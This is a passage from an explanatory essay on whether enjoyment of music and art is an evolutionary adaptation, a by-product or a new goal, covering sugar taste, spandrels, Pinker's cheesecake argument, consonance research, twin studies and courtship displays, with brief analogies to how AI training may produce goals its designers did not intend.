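# Art, music and play: adaptations, by-products or new human goals?

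## Adaptation, by-product, proxy and new goal

People everywhere sing, decorate things, tell stories and play, giving these activities time and effort that they could have spent on food, shelter or children. Biologists and psychologists have long asked why. Some think natural selection favoured a liking for music or pictures because it helped our ancestors to survive and breed. Others think the liking is a side effect of abilities that were useful for other reasons, or something that people invented and then taught to each other. Researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have lately joined the discussion because training an AI system, like natural selection, rewards results without directly writing the agent's goals.

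In a draft for *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin counted the capacity for song among the most mysterious attributes of man, "for it leads to no good". In the published book he wrote, more guardedly, that neither enjoying nor producing music is of the least direct use to people in their ordinary habits of life. He went on to propose an indirect use in courtship.

No comparable mystery surrounds the taste for sugar, which makes it a good place to learn the vocabulary.

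### The taste for sugar

Some inherited differences between individuals of a species affect how many young they raise. Over the generations, variants that lead to more surviving young become common, a process called natural selection. *Fitness* is how well a gene or its carrier gets copies into later generations. *Inclusive fitness* also counts the copies that relatives carry, so a woman who helps her sister's children grow up increases her own inclusive fitness. An *adaptation* is a trait that exists because it increased fitness in the past.

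The liking for sweetness fits this definition well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, summarizes its history in his essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. One ancestor who liked sugar ate an apple and reproduced, another did the same, and a few thousand generations later everybody carried the gene. Sugar supplied calories, which were scarce. The liking also appears before anyone could have taught it. The twin study *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* notes that the newborns of most mammals, including humans, respond to sweet tastes with pleased faces and sucking, a bias that would draw them to breast milk. An animal with a different diet can do without it. *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) traced the domestic cat's lack of interest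 in sweet things to a receptor gene that has stopped working.

An adaptation can outlive the conditions that made it useful. According to the review *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, when food was scarce, a strong preference for sweetness led people to eat ripe fruit before it spoiled or somebody else took it. Now that refined sugar is widely available, the same preference contributes to obesity and diabetes. It is still an adaptation. In *The Past Explains the Present*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that a trait's current effect on fitness has no bearing on why it exists.

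### By-products and reused parts

Selection also brings along traits that it never favoured. A common name for such a *by-product* comes from church architecture. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, began with St Mark's in Venice, whose dome rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle they leave a tapering triangular space, a spandrel. Mosaic artists filled each of the four spaces with an evangelist above and a man pouring water from a pitcher below, and the figures fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them. In fact the arches made the spaces, and the artists used what was there. (Strictly, the spaces in Venice are pendentives. In *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, Gould later defended "spandrel" as a word for leftover spaces in general.)

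Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists habitually mistake a trait's use for the reason it evolved. One of their examples was Barash's experiment on mountain bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was out foraging, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The returning males attacked the dummy, and to a lesser degree their own mates, most fiercely the first time. Barash inferred that this was a defence against cuckoldry, which would serve no purpose once the eggs were laid. Gould and Lewontin replied that the males might have learned that the dummy was not a real bird. Showing it to a male for the first time after laying would test this. When another team repeated the experiment with a closely related species, the males never attacked their mates, and the team explained the difference with a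 second adaptive story.

Other biologists thought the attack went too far. Queller (1995) called the spandrels paper a manifesto and a rhetorical masterpiece, and judged that several authors had already answered its arguments. Tooby and Cosmides accept that traits can be by-products, as well as adaptations or random effects, but they hold that researchers can usually recognise a by-product only after describing the adaptations, because it is what remains. They identify adaptations by "special design", a fit between a trait and an ancestral problem that is too precise and reliable to be due to chance. The tongue's ability to detect sugar easily meets this standard. It is unclear whether a taste for string quartets does, which is partly why the psychologist Steven Pinker could start such a quarrel by calling music "auditory cheesecake".

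Part of the difficulty is deciding what the trait is. Gould and Lewontin describe the human chin as the product of two interacting growth fields in the jaw, although it looks like a trait with its own purpose. Honing and Ploeger (2012), in *Cognition and the Evolution of Music*, similarly distinguish *musicality*, the capacities that develop spontaneously in people, such as hearing a regular beat, from *music*, which is what societies build on those capacities. Selection might have favoured musicality without favouring any particular kind of music, or music at all.

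A trait can also take on a new use. In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) coined that word for a feature that now helps its bearer but that selection did not build for its present role. Their best-known example is an account of feathers that they borrowed without endorsing. In that account, feathers first kept the ancestors of birds warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped to catch insects, and later made flight possible. Selection refined them after each change of use. The black heron of Africa also uses its feathered wings to shade shallow water, which helps it to see fish.

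The taste for sugar is a better-documented case. Birds appear to lack one of the genes mammals use to taste sweetness, so the hummingbird's fondness for nectar was puzzling. The review *A Matter of Taste* explains that mutations turned the hummingbird's savoury receptor, which detects amino acids (the building blocks of protein), into one that detects sugar. In *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off*, Cockburn, Ko and colleagues (2022) then reconstructed the receptors of extinct ancestors. The receptor of the common ancestor of swifts and hummingbirds responded only to amino acids, but that of the ancestor of all living hummingbirds also responded to sugars, so the change happened at least 22 million years ago.

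The receptor's older function, detecting amino acids, still affects behaviour. Wild hummingbirds took long drinks of very concentrated solutions of three amino acids that activate the receptor strongly, but showed no preference for a fourth that does not. The richest nectars that Cockburn and colleagues mention contain about a fifteenth of that concentration. No flower produces nectar that concentrated, so the birds' taste for these solutions looks like a by-product of a receptor with two functions.

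Gould and Vrba coined the word "exaptation" and applied it only where a trait's present use raises fitness. By that rule, composing fugues is a by-product of a brain that evolved for other work, unless there is evidence that composing helped people leave descendants. Gould and Vrba did suspect that most of what the brain now does for human survival is exaptation.

### What selection rewards and what people want

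None of these histories requires an animal to know anything about fitness. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of Israeli kibbutzim, which raised unrelated children together in small groups from infancy. Those children later showed no sexual interest in each other, probably because of a mechanism that reduces attraction between people who spent early childhood together. Among our ancestors such companions were usually siblings, so the mechanism reduced inbreeding. It still worked in the kibbutz, where the children were unrelated. Tooby and Cosmides see no need to look for a hidden reproductive gain in avoiding these eligible partners, as a theorist would have to if people strove to maximise fitness, because the mechanism responds to its cue whatever the result. Yudkowsky's title summarises the view that individuals execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness.

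He also separates four things that people conflate when they talk about a trait's "purpose". The cause of a taste bud is a long line of ancestors who ate sweet things and had children. Its shape is a molecular sensor that feeds into the brain's reward circuits. Its consequence, for someone in a rich country, may be too much chocolate, extra weight and fewer dates. The fourth is what the chocolate means to the person eating it, which neither the cause nor the consequence determines.

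In another essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky gives a mainly historical explanation of why selection did not produce creatures that simply want descendants and work out the rest. An animal without foresight cannot reason that fat eaten in autumn will carry it through the winter to mate in spring. Selection could, however, make the taste of fat rewarding, since that taste went together with breeding success in the long run. By the time human ancestors could plan, they already had these rewards, and they used planning to get more of them. Replacing the rewards with one explicit goal would have required a wholesale redesign, which selection cannot produce that quickly. A wish for fitness would also have been of little use to someone who did not know what produces it, and biologists worked out the concept only in the twentieth century. Yudkowsky grants that a pure fitness-seeker, born with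 all the relevant knowledge, is possible in principle.

The taste of sugar is therefore a *proxy*, meaning something people pursue that used to go together with what selection rewarded. The sweetener sucralose provides a sweet taste without any energy. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an outline of a book on AI risk by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses sucralose to make the point that selection favoured people who enjoyed the taste of sugar and did not directly give them a desire for calories.

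A *spurious goal* is one that an evolved or trained agent has although the designer or process that shaped it did not aim at it. An *omitted goal* is one that the designer or process did aim at but the agent lacks. Selection has no intentions, so "aim" here can mean only what it consistently rewarded, and writers on AI dispute how far the comparison with evolution holds. Humans illustrate both terms. *Thou Art Godshatter* gives the examples of chocolate, sex with birth control and recordings of Bach, which people want whether or not any children result. People hardly want fitness itself. Their love of children comes closest, but parents do not seem to love their children as carriers of genes. Soares expects that if children could exchange their genomes for silicon, their parents would not feel that nearly everything of value had gone.

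The two faults need not occur together. Someone who wanted descendants above everything else and also loved opera would have a spurious goal but no omitted goal.

### Three questions

Whether the case is a frog's call or a nursery rhyme, it helps to ask three things separately.

1. *Origin*: did selection favour the liking, did the liking come along with something else, or did culture make it?
2. *Content*: does the creature want the activity for its own sake?
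3. *Distance*: could someone who knew only the selection pressure have predicted the thing wanted?

Yudkowsky imagines an alien who studies human evolution from outside. Knowing that our ancestors needed energy and salt, the alien predicts that people will want bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and does not think of ice cream. In *i ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes*, a blogger tries the dish and likes it. The post explains that Yudkowsky meant the example as a warning that people may know how they trained an AI and still not know what it will want. One reader replied that ice cream is easier to foresee than this suggests, because anybody who has to feed millions will keep cows rather than bears, and will use cream and plant sugar before tallow and honey. That is fair, but it relies on facts about farming as well as on the selection pressure. Ice cream is still fairly hard to predict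 from the pressure alone. Sucralose is even harder, since it lacks the energy that made sweetness worth liking. The hummingbird's love of nectar is easy to predict because the bird lives on flowers, even though its receptor evolved by a roundabout route.

### Soares's replacement test

Content is harder to establish. Soares, who works on AI safety, offered a thought experiment that helps when he answered people who objected to his claim that humans do not maximise inclusive fitness. Suppose someone tells you that your enjoyment of sights is an inefficient way of getting your genes copied. This person offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and moving art with a module that does everything the enjoyment originally did, such as leading you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. The module uses mechanical reasoning that is more far-sighted than your evolved instincts. If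 possible mates would like you less because fine art leaves you cold, the person will also make you more attractive, by exactly enough to cancel the loss. Soares asks whether you would accept the offer.

Soares would refuse, and he invites others who would do the same to consider whether their refusal came from a count of future children and nieces or from an attachment to the enjoyment itself.

The *replacement test* generalises his question: would someone give up a liking if something else fully supplied its useful effects? Someone who would give it up wanted the effects, while someone who would keep it has, at least in part, a *goal held for its own sake*, something they want even when it brings none of its usual results.

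Soares raises a counterargument himself. Probably no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, because selection would already have found it. If so, the module could not exist, and refusing it gives up nothing. Enjoying green valleys may be about as good a way to find safe ones as a brain like ours could have had. Soares calls the objection reasonable but thinks his main point still holds, because living as a human being does not feel like optimising for genes. To sharpen the contrast, he proposes a second bargain that a real fitness-maximiser would accept at once, in which you die now and your atoms become something that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can.

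A refusal is not conclusive, because people may distrust the surgeon, dislike any tampering with their minds, or suspect that the enjoyment does them some good that the module's maker overlooked, such as comfort in grief. The test is only as good as its list of useful effects, and nobody has a complete list for music or stories. It also relies on people's predictions of their own choices. Sucralose avoids this problem because buying it is an actual choice. Someone who only wants to stay slim can drink water, so whoever pays for a sweet drink without calories is paying for the sweetness. Animals cannot answer hypothetical questions, so observers have to look for behaviour that persists without its usual results.

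Knowing where a liking came from does not tell us how it would fare in this test, which concerns what a creature wants now rather than the history of its ancestors or teachers. Selection favoured the taste for sweetness because of the calories, but people want sweetness even without them. If music proved to be a pure by-product, a listener who would refuse Soares's surgeon would be just as attached to it. If it proved to be an adaptation for courtship, that would not mean that singers sing to find a partner. Cultural practices also differ in whether people want them for their own sake. Hardly anyone would go on filling in tax returns if the state got its money and information by other means, while plenty of people do crosswords that earn them nothing.

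The taste for sugar can therefore be a proxy in evolutionary terms and an end in itself for the person eating. Whether such an end is a new goal depends largely on how far it is from what selection rewarded. Sweetness is so close that one could fairly call it an indirect form of an old goal, but that description becomes harder to defend as what people want becomes harder to predict.

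## The pleasure of melody and the cheesecake argument

A taste for sweetness usually led our ancestors to food worth eating. People in every known society also enjoy melodies, but it is less obvious how that pleasure would have helped our ancestors. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), Steven Pinker proposed that music pleases us much as a rich dessert does, by supplying in concentrated form several things we evolved to like for other reasons.

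The general idea predates Pinker. Herbert Spencer argued in 1857 that music grew out of the cadences of impassioned speech, and William James wrote in 1890 that it was a mere accident of having a hearing organ. Pinker went further by naming the parts of the mind that music might exploit.

### Pinker's argument

Pinker starts from the view that natural selection shaped many human mental faculties, and that many of our pleasures, such as the taste for sugar, are proxies. People later learned to manufacture the pleasant signals in purer and stronger doses than nature provides, as cooks did when they packed fat and sugar into cheesecake. We can explain why we enjoy cheesecake without supposing that our ancestors evolved a taste for it, and the same is true of music if each of the pleasures it combines has its own explanation.

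The neuroscientist Patel (2010), in *Music, biological evolution, and the brain*, finds five such faculties in Pinker's account. The first is language, because melodies resemble prosody, the rhythm and intonation that people must follow to understand each other's speech. The second is auditory scene analysis, the sorting of sound into separate sources, such as a voice and a stream. Musical notes have the regular structure that helps a listener recognise a single source. The third responds to human emotional calls, such as sobs and whoops, and the fourth to sounds such as thunder, wind or growls, which once helped people judge whether a place was safe. Music contains patterns that resemble both. The fifth is the control of movement, which musical rhythms engage because useful activities like walking, running and digging are also steadily repetitive. Pinker adds that some of the pleasure may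 come from accidental wiring between the circuits for hearing, emotion, language and movement.

Pinker concludes that music is "useless" as far as biological cause and effect are concerned. Many musicians and scientists took this as an insult. But the argument is only about biological fitness, and Pinker later wrote that the arts could be by-products and still be among the most valuable human activities.

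Patel points out that if music is a by-product, as Pinker argues, every component of musical ability should either serve some other purpose or be learned. Music should therefore share brain processes with speech and other kinds of hearing. Babies should respond early to features that music shares with voices, and learn their own culture's scales by listening. Brain damage that impairs musical ability should usually impair something else too, unless it destroys learned musical knowledge or cuts a connection in the brain.

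One apparent counterexample involves tonality, the sense that some notes of a scale are more stable than others, so that a tune seems to come to rest on its home note. Some patients with brain damage lose this sense but keep their language. But brain imaging of healthy people shows overlap between the processing of harmony and of grammar. Patel proposes that people store knowledge of chords separately from knowledge of words, but use the same limited resources to fit either into a sequence. Damage to the stored knowledge of chords would then affect music alone. If so, following difficult harmony and difficult grammar at the same time should also cause interference, and several experiments have found that it does.

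A brain region that handles only music would not refute Pinker's view that music is a by-product. Writing is at most about six thousand years old, too recent for the brain to have evolved a specialisation for it, yet literate people have brain regions that specialise in recognising written characters. Some reading disorders also have a genetic component. In *Fundamental Issues in the Evolutionary Psychology of Music*, Justus and Hutsler (2005) therefore require evidence both of an innate constraint on how the mind develops and that this constraint is specific to music before they will call music an adaptation, and the location of music processing in the brain establishes neither.

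### Why some notes sound good together

Researchers have studied the liking for consonance more closely than any other part of Pinker's account. Notes are consonant when they sound pleasant together and dissonant when they clash. A sung note consists of a fundamental frequency and a series of higher tones, called harmonics, at whole-number multiples of that frequency. A voice singing at 200 hertz (vibrations per second) also produces tones at 400, 600, 800 and so on. A second voice singing a fifth higher, at 300 hertz, adds harmonics at 600, 900, 1,200 and so on. Those at 600 and 1,200 match harmonics of the lower voice, and all the frequencies are multiples of 100, as they would be if one deep voice produced them. If the second voice is only a semitone higher, the smallest step on a piano, it sings at about 212 hertz. Its harmonics at 424 and 636 are then close to the first voice's at 400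 and 600 but don't match them.

According to the *vocal similarity hypothesis*, people prefer the fifth because it resembles a voice. *Musical consonance* (McBride, 2025), a review of the evidence, explains how this might work. Human voices are harmonic, and hearing them correctly matters, so people become good at processing harmonic sounds through evolution, during childhood, or both. That alone would not make such sounds pleasant, so the hypothesis needs a further assumption, such as that the brain releases a reward when it predicts a sound correctly. Musicians then use the pleasant intervals more often, and familiarity makes listeners like them more.

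The main rival explanation is that people dislike *roughness*, the buzzing that arises when two tones are close in frequency. It follows from a simple identity:

sin(2πf₁t) + sin(2πf₂t) = 2 cos(π|f₁ − f₂|t) · sin(π(f₁ + f₂)t)

The left side describes two tones of frequencies f₁ and f₂ sounding together, where t is time. The right side describes the same vibration as a single tone, midway between them, whose loudness swells |f₁ − f₂| times a second. For example, tones at 400 and 424 hertz amount to a tone at 412 hertz that swells 24 times a second. The inner ear has trouble separating two frequencies this close, so people hear the swelling. Most dislike it at rates between about 15 and 100 times a second, which would explain why the semitone sounds harsh.

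This dislike could also come from outside music. Screams and the distress calls of many mammals are unusually rough, so people may have evolved or learned to find roughness alarming. If either explanation is correct, the musical preference comes from the way hearing already worked. Biologists who study courtship call this kind of preference a *sensory bias*. A third possibility is that people like the intervals they grew up with.

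The three explanations are hard to tell apart because they rank the familiar intervals in nearly the same order. McBride describes some ways around this. When experimenters play one tone to each ear, most of the roughness disappears but people still have clear preferences, so roughness cannot be the whole explanation. Another study used the sound of a carillon, a set of tower bells whose overtones are partly out of line with the harmonic series. A roughness model correctly predicted that listeners would switch their preference from the major third to the minor third, which familiarity does not easily explain. But harmonicity models, which score how well the overtones of several notes line up, have also predicted many such surprises.

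The evidence has other weaknesses. Researchers have not agreed on a mathematical definition of harmonicity, and the model that best matches people's ratings includes an arbitrarily chosen setting. Early experiments on roughness asked listeners how dissonant the tones were, which makes it nearly circular to say that roughness causes dissonance. Some roughness models still depend on nineteenth-century measurements, including one set from a single listener.

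People almost everywhere dislike very small intervals, including people who have heard little Western music, but they agree much less about other intervals. In a study of ten countries, average ratings correlated at about 0.7 between countries (1 would be perfect agreement). Yet the ratings of Mexican and Indian participants were unrelated, and Mexicans found the tritone, which Western theory treats as dissonant, more pleasant than the fifth. Research on other animals has barely begun. In the most thorough experiment, 39 mice could enter a chamber for water while sounds played. They left sooner when they heard any of four musical intervals than in silence, whether or not the interval was consonant. They also preferred tones that swelled 15 to 70 times a second to steady ones, whereas humans prefer steady tones, but mice hear so differently that the rates may not be comparable.

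McBride thinks roughness currently has the strongest support across cultures. Harmonic voices may still have shaped musical taste, but nobody has yet isolated their contribution. None of the competing explanations requires selection for music, which helps Pinker's case.

They do less to explain why anybody listens to a whole tune. *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences* found that people like melodies most when they are moderately predictable. If melodies pleased us only by being easy to process, we would like the most predictable ones best. The finding also gives little support to the idea that more of a pleasant ingredient is always better. People preferred small surprises in melodies whose next note was generally easy to guess, and larger surprises where it was uncertain. A reward for learning to predict sounds would fit this pattern better than a simple taste for harmony.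 Such a reward would be useful far beyond music, so it too is compatible with music being a by-product.

### A network that picks out music

In *How AI gets musical instinct*, Kim, Kim and Jeong (2024) tested whether sensitivity to music can arise without any pressure to develop it. They trained an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, to recognise everyday sounds from AudioSet, Google's large collection of recordings. They did not teach it to recognise music. After training, some of its units responded strongly to classical, pop, rock, jazz and electronic music, but very little to speech, animals or machinery.

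Like music-sensitive populations of neurons in the human brain, these units respond less to music that has been cut into short segments and shuffled. This suggests that both register how music unfolds over time as well as how it sounds at each moment. The units depended on the network learning in a way that generalised to new recordings. When Kim, Kim and Jeong silenced them, the network became considerably worse at processing other natural sounds.

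That last result matters for Pinker's argument because it suggests how a brain that selection had shaped only for ordinary sounds could contain cells that look specialised for music. The units helped the network to recognise other things, but they happened to respond most strongly to music. Someone who recorded from them without knowing their history might therefore conclude that they had evolved to detect music. The experiment does not establish that human brains developed this way, and it covers only the rudimentary stages of musical processing.

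It also doesn't explain the pleasure. The training rewarded the network for recognizing sounds correctly, and nothing in it made the network seek out one sound over another. A unit that responds to jazz would lead the network to seek out jazz only if the unit were linked to whatever guides the network's choices. People can also recognize music without wanting to hear it.

### Babies, twins and people whom music leaves cold

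Newborns respond to rhythm and melody, and infants can remember particular tunes in detail for a long time. Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of music in credible signaling*, cite these findings against the by-product view. The findings do show that music does not depend on lessons or adult abilities. But a baby who responds to melody may be using the same hearing it uses to follow the rise and fall of a voice. Stronger evidence would be a response to music that babies show early, before they have had much chance to learn it, and do not show to other sounds with similar pitch and rhythm.

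A few adults hear normally and enjoy other things but get little or no pleasure from music. Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés review this condition, called *specific musical anhedonia*, in *Understanding individual differences to specific rewards through music*. The condition is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Pinker's comparison of music with drugs. If music merely stimulated the same pleasures as everything else, people who respond normally to food and sex should also respond to music.

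Musical anhedonia is less of a problem for Pinker's argument if the fault lies in the connection between hearing and reward. *The pleasurable urge to move to music* (2025) notes that researchers have begun to see the condition this way, though they do not agree on which brain areas are involved. The same study found that people with musical anhedonia still feel a pleasurable urge to move when they hear music. This fits Pinker's picture of several separate pleasures, one of which can fail while another survives. It would be useful to test whether these people also take less pleasure in kind voices or birdsong. If they do, the missing connection serves hearing in general. A lifelong deficit that affected music alone would be harder for Pinker to explain, although reading disorders show that even a selective deficit with a genetic basis can affect an ability that is not an adaptation.

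Much the same applies to congenital amusia, or lifelong tone-deafness. *The neuroscience of music perception*, a 2025 review, describes it as a disconnection syndrome, with altered pathways between areas of the brain. In one study the review covers, 16 people with amusia and 16 without it reacted similarly to harmony at first and differed only later, when integrating the sounds. It isn't obvious that this ability to integrate sounds evolved specifically for music.

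The best recent evidence about the genetics of musical enjoyment comes from a Swedish study, *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment* (2025). Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues gave 9,169 twins a questionnaire about how rewarding they find music, covering emotional reactions, managing moods with music, seeking out new music, and the pleasure of moving to music and sharing it. Identical twins have essentially the same genes, whereas other twins share on average half of the variants that differ between people. If both kinds of twins share their surroundings to a similar degree, greater similarity between identical twins' answers indicates genetic influence. Scores correlated at 0.55 between identical twins and 0.24 between the others. Using a statistical model, Bignardi and colleagues estimated that genetic differences account for 54% of the variation in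 enjoyment.

They then asked whether these genetic influences were specific to music enjoyment. Many of the twins had also taken tests of melody, pitch and rhythm perception and answered questions about their general sensitivity to rewards. About 70% of the genetic contribution to music enjoyment was separate from both, while 12% overlapped with musical perception and 18% with general reward sensitivity. The different kinds of musical enjoyment also had partly different genetic influences.

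So enjoying music involves more than a good ear and a cheerful disposition. But the researchers compared it with only two other traits, so the remaining 70% of the genetic contribution may not all be specific to music. Some of it might also affect how strongly people react to voices, for example. A more basic problem is that heritability concerns differences between people, whereas the question of adaptation is why people have the trait at all. Genes build human eyes, but the number of eyes has almost no heritability because nearly everyone has two. People could differ genetically in how much they enjoy music whether selection favoured that enjoyment, opposed it or did not affect it.

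### Invention, adaptation or both

Patel agrees with Pinker that people invented music using abilities they already had, but disagrees that this makes it biologically trivial. He thinks music, like reading, is a "transformative technology of the mind". Practising it can have lasting effects on language, attention and other nonmusical abilities. These effects occur within a lifetime and do not explain why anyone takes up music. Patel thinks its emotional power and its usefulness in ritual and memory draw people to it.

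His comparison with fire answers a common argument for adaptation by showing that a practice can be ancient and universal without being an adaptation. Every human culture controls fire, and people have done so since deep in prehistory, but few people would say that selection gave us an instinct for making it. Fire is universal because people everywhere want warmth, light and cooked food.

Patel also draws on the ability to move in time to a beat, which looks inborn because nobody teaches small children to bob to music. He suggests that it comes from the brain circuits for vocal learning, the ability to imitate new sounds, which humans share with parrots and a few other groups of animals. A sulphur-crested cockatoo kept time with a song at several speeds, up to 20% slower or faster than the original, though only in bouts. Parrots are not known to move to a beat in the wild, so selection for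 doing so is unlikely to explain the skill. Rhesus macaques, which are not vocal learners, failed to tap in time with a metronome after more than a year of training for four hours a day, six days a week. Mehr and colleagues point to evidence of beat-keeping in many species, which raises doubts about how closely it depends on vocal learning, but the cockatoo is still a good example of a musical skill that arose as a by-product of another ability.

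Mehr and colleagues nevertheless find the by-product view unconvincing, for six reasons. Song-like calls evolved independently in birds, marine mammals, primates and insects. Music occurs in all human societies and has a complex, grammar-like structure. It appears early in life and is associated with specialised neural responses and specific deficits. It is also at least 40,000 years old, judging by the earliest known flutes. They concede that none of these facts is sufficient alone, but think the facts together justify looking for an adaptation.

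Several of the reasons for thinking music is an adaptation count only against versions of the by-product view that Pinker does not hold. Music's universality is evidence that it is not a by-product of some local custom, its early development that it is not a by-product of adult abilities, and the flutes that it is not a recent invention. But the faculties on Pinker's list are also universal, develop early and are older than any flute. Evidence of neural specialisation is also weaker now that an artificial neural network has developed music-selective units while learning about other sounds. Song in other animals shows that selection can produce singers, but not that it did so in humans.

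Complex design is the strongest of the six, since a chance arrangement of leftover parts is unlikely to produce grammar-like structure. But learning and cultural change can also produce complex things, such as writing systems. The case for adaptation would be stronger if particular features of music closely fit a particular problem that our ancestors faced. Mehr and colleagues propose two such problems: advertising a group's strength and assuring infants of a parent's attention.

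Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues reply to their critics in *Toward a productive evolutionary understanding of music* (2021). They accept that researchers should presume a trait to be a by-product until they have evidence otherwise, and say that most traits of any species are by-products. They also grant that Pinker is right in one sense, because once people had evolved some basic musical abilities, culture could exploit them as artificial sweeteners exploit the taste for sugar. The remaining dispute is whether any of the abilities that culture exploits evolved *for* music.

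Harrison and Seale (2021), in *Against unitary theories of music evolution*, think Mehr and colleagues dismiss by-product explanations too quickly. Edward Hagen, one of the four scientists behind the signalling proposal, says the cheesecake hypothesis cannot be completely dismissed but does not explain the evidence as a whole very well (*War songs and lullabies behind origins of music*, Washington State University).

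People may also have invented music, and selection may then have improved their capacity for it. Trainor (2015), in *The origins of music in auditory scene analysis*, proposes that music began as a cultural creation fitted to existing features of hearing, and that its emotional and social benefits may later have led to adaptations. Patel has moved towards this view. *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding* (Savage, Loui and colleagues, 2021) quotes him in 2018 on the possibility that invented music had unplanned benefits for social cohesion, and builds on his suggestion that selection followed. Fire-making is also an invention, and the human gut may be partly an adaptation to it. Patel mentions the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's argument that cooking changed human evolution, because people who ate softer, more digestible food could manage with smaller guts.

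### Origin, content and distance

The by-product explanation of music's *origin* works best for the individual preferences and abilities that music relies on. The dislike of very small intervals probably has little to do with selection for music, and the same may be true of the ability to keep time. The explanation is less certain for the strong and widespread desire to make and hear music. The evidence from infants, twins and musical anhedonia can be explained without selection for that desire, but it doesn't rule out such selection at a later stage.

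People probably like different things about music. The Swedish questionnaire covered both the thrill of a piece and its use in managing a mood or feeling close to other people. Someone who plays music only to calm down might give it up for an equally pleasant pill, and so fail the replacement test. Many listeners would surely keep it even if they were already calm and had plenty of company, so for them music is a goal held for its own sake.

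Music is further from what selection rewarded than sucralose, which imitates one familiar taste. If Pinker is right, an observer who knew that our ancestors had to recognise voices, separate sounds and coordinate their steps might have predicted that we would like clear voices and steady rhythms, but would have had little reason to expect people to spend years learning the cello or to sit silently while someone else plays it.

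## Courtship displays, from frog calls to human musicians

Savage and colleagues quote Darwin's proposal that our ancestors first made music "for the sake of charming the opposite sex". He thought language later developed from these musical abilities. If he was right, selection directly favoured at least some musical abilities, and part of our pleasure in music began as a preference for certain partners.

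*Sexual selection* is Darwin's name for selection through success in getting mates. Some of it works through fights between rivals, but displays such as birdsong depend more on the choices of the other sex, usually females. Singing can evolve even if it shortens males' lives, because males whose songs females prefer can leave more young than other males. Biologists have three main explanations for why females have such preferences: runaway selection, costly signalling and sensory bias.

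### How a taste for display can evolve

According to the review *Love songs and serenades*, Darwin supposed that the traits females choose could be completely arbitrary. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher described how a preference for such a trait could spread. In a bird species, for example, 100 long-tailed and 100 short-tailed males might hatch. Long tails make males easier to catch, so only 80 of the long-tailed males survive to breed, while all the short-tailed ones do. Of 180 females, 36 accept only long tails and the other 144 mate at random. The long-tailed males then get 100 matings (36 plus 64) and the short-tailed males get 80, so long tails become more common despite the danger.

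The young of the choosy females tend to inherit genes for both their father's long tail and their mother's preference for it, although only sons grow the tail and only daughters use the preference. When long-tailed sons have many young, they therefore spread the preference along with the tail. More females then choose long tails, which increases the advantage of having one, and even longer tails may start to bring more matings. This process, called *runaway selection*, stops when the danger of a longer tail cancels out the extra matings. It may never start if being choosy is a large disadvantage to females, for example because of the time they spend searching. The long-tailed males in this example need not be healthier or better fathers.

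The zoologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that females prefer expensive displays because they reveal something about the male. A display of this kind is a *costly signal*, and Zahavi called it a handicap. Mehr and colleagues state the requirement: sending the signal must cost less for individuals who have the advertised quality than for those who lack it, so that faking it costs more than it is worth. For a courtship display this means:

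cost to a fit male < value of being chosen < cost to an unfit male

Suppose being chosen as a mate raises a male's fitness by 4 units, while displaying lowers it by 2 if he is fit and by 6 if he is unfit. A fit male who displays and is chosen then gains 2 overall, whereas an unfit male loses 2 and does better not to display. Females who prefer displaying males will therefore mate with fit ones, and selection will favour this preference if fit males father healthier young or look after them better.

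A large handicap is not enough to make the signal honest. If the handicap were 2 for every male, they would all display and females would learn nothing. If being chosen were worth 7, an unfit male would gain 1 by displaying, so the signal would also stop working unless the display became harder.

Bowerbirds show how difficult it can be to tell these explanations apart. The males of many species in Australia and New Guinea build a structure of sticks, called a bower, and decorate it with objects such as feathers, flowers and shells. A female visits several bowers, mates with one of the owners and raises the young alone in a nest elsewhere. Males also steal decorations and wreck each other's bowers, so a well-kept bower may show that its owner can defend it. A weaker male would have to spend much more effort to keep up the same display, as costly signalling requires. But costly signalling does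 not explain why male satin bowerbirds collect blue objects in particular. Runaway selection could have favoured blue by chance, or blue may have caught the females' attention before any male collected it.

In that last case, the display would have evolved to exploit a sensory bias. The standard example is the túngara frog of Central America. The male's basic call is a whine, to which he can add one or more short "chucks". UT Austin's *Which Mating Call to Choose?* recounts how Stanley Rand and Michael Ryan showed in the early 1980s that females prefer the more complex calls. When researchers play the two kinds of call from different loudspeakers, females hop towards the complex call about 84% of the time, according to James, Woolley and colleagues (2026), in *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals*.

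In *The evolution of music*, Dubourg describes female túngara frogs as having preferred low-frequency chucks before males evolved the ability to produce them. Biologists can look for such a history by playing the sound to females of related species whose males do not make it. Frog-eating bats and blood-sucking flies also prefer complex calls, which include chucks. A bat does not benefit from a frog's genes, so a call can evidently attract listeners for reasons unrelated to the caller's quality. The bats also make chucks dangerous, but that would make a chuck an honest signal only if the danger were greater for unfit males.

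These explanations can all apply to the same display. A sensory bias might start a preference, and runaway selection might strengthen it until the display became so demanding that only fit males could produce it.

### Human listeners and animal calls

If preferences often come from the way hearing works, and much of that is shared across animals, then people might like the same calls that frogs and birds do. James and colleagues tested this with an online game, using 110 pairs of sounds from 16 species of insects, frogs, birds and mammals. In earlier experiments, the animals had preferred one sound in each pair, choosing it between 55% and 93% of the time. In the game, 4,196 players from around the world gave 48,567 answers about which sound in a pair they liked more.

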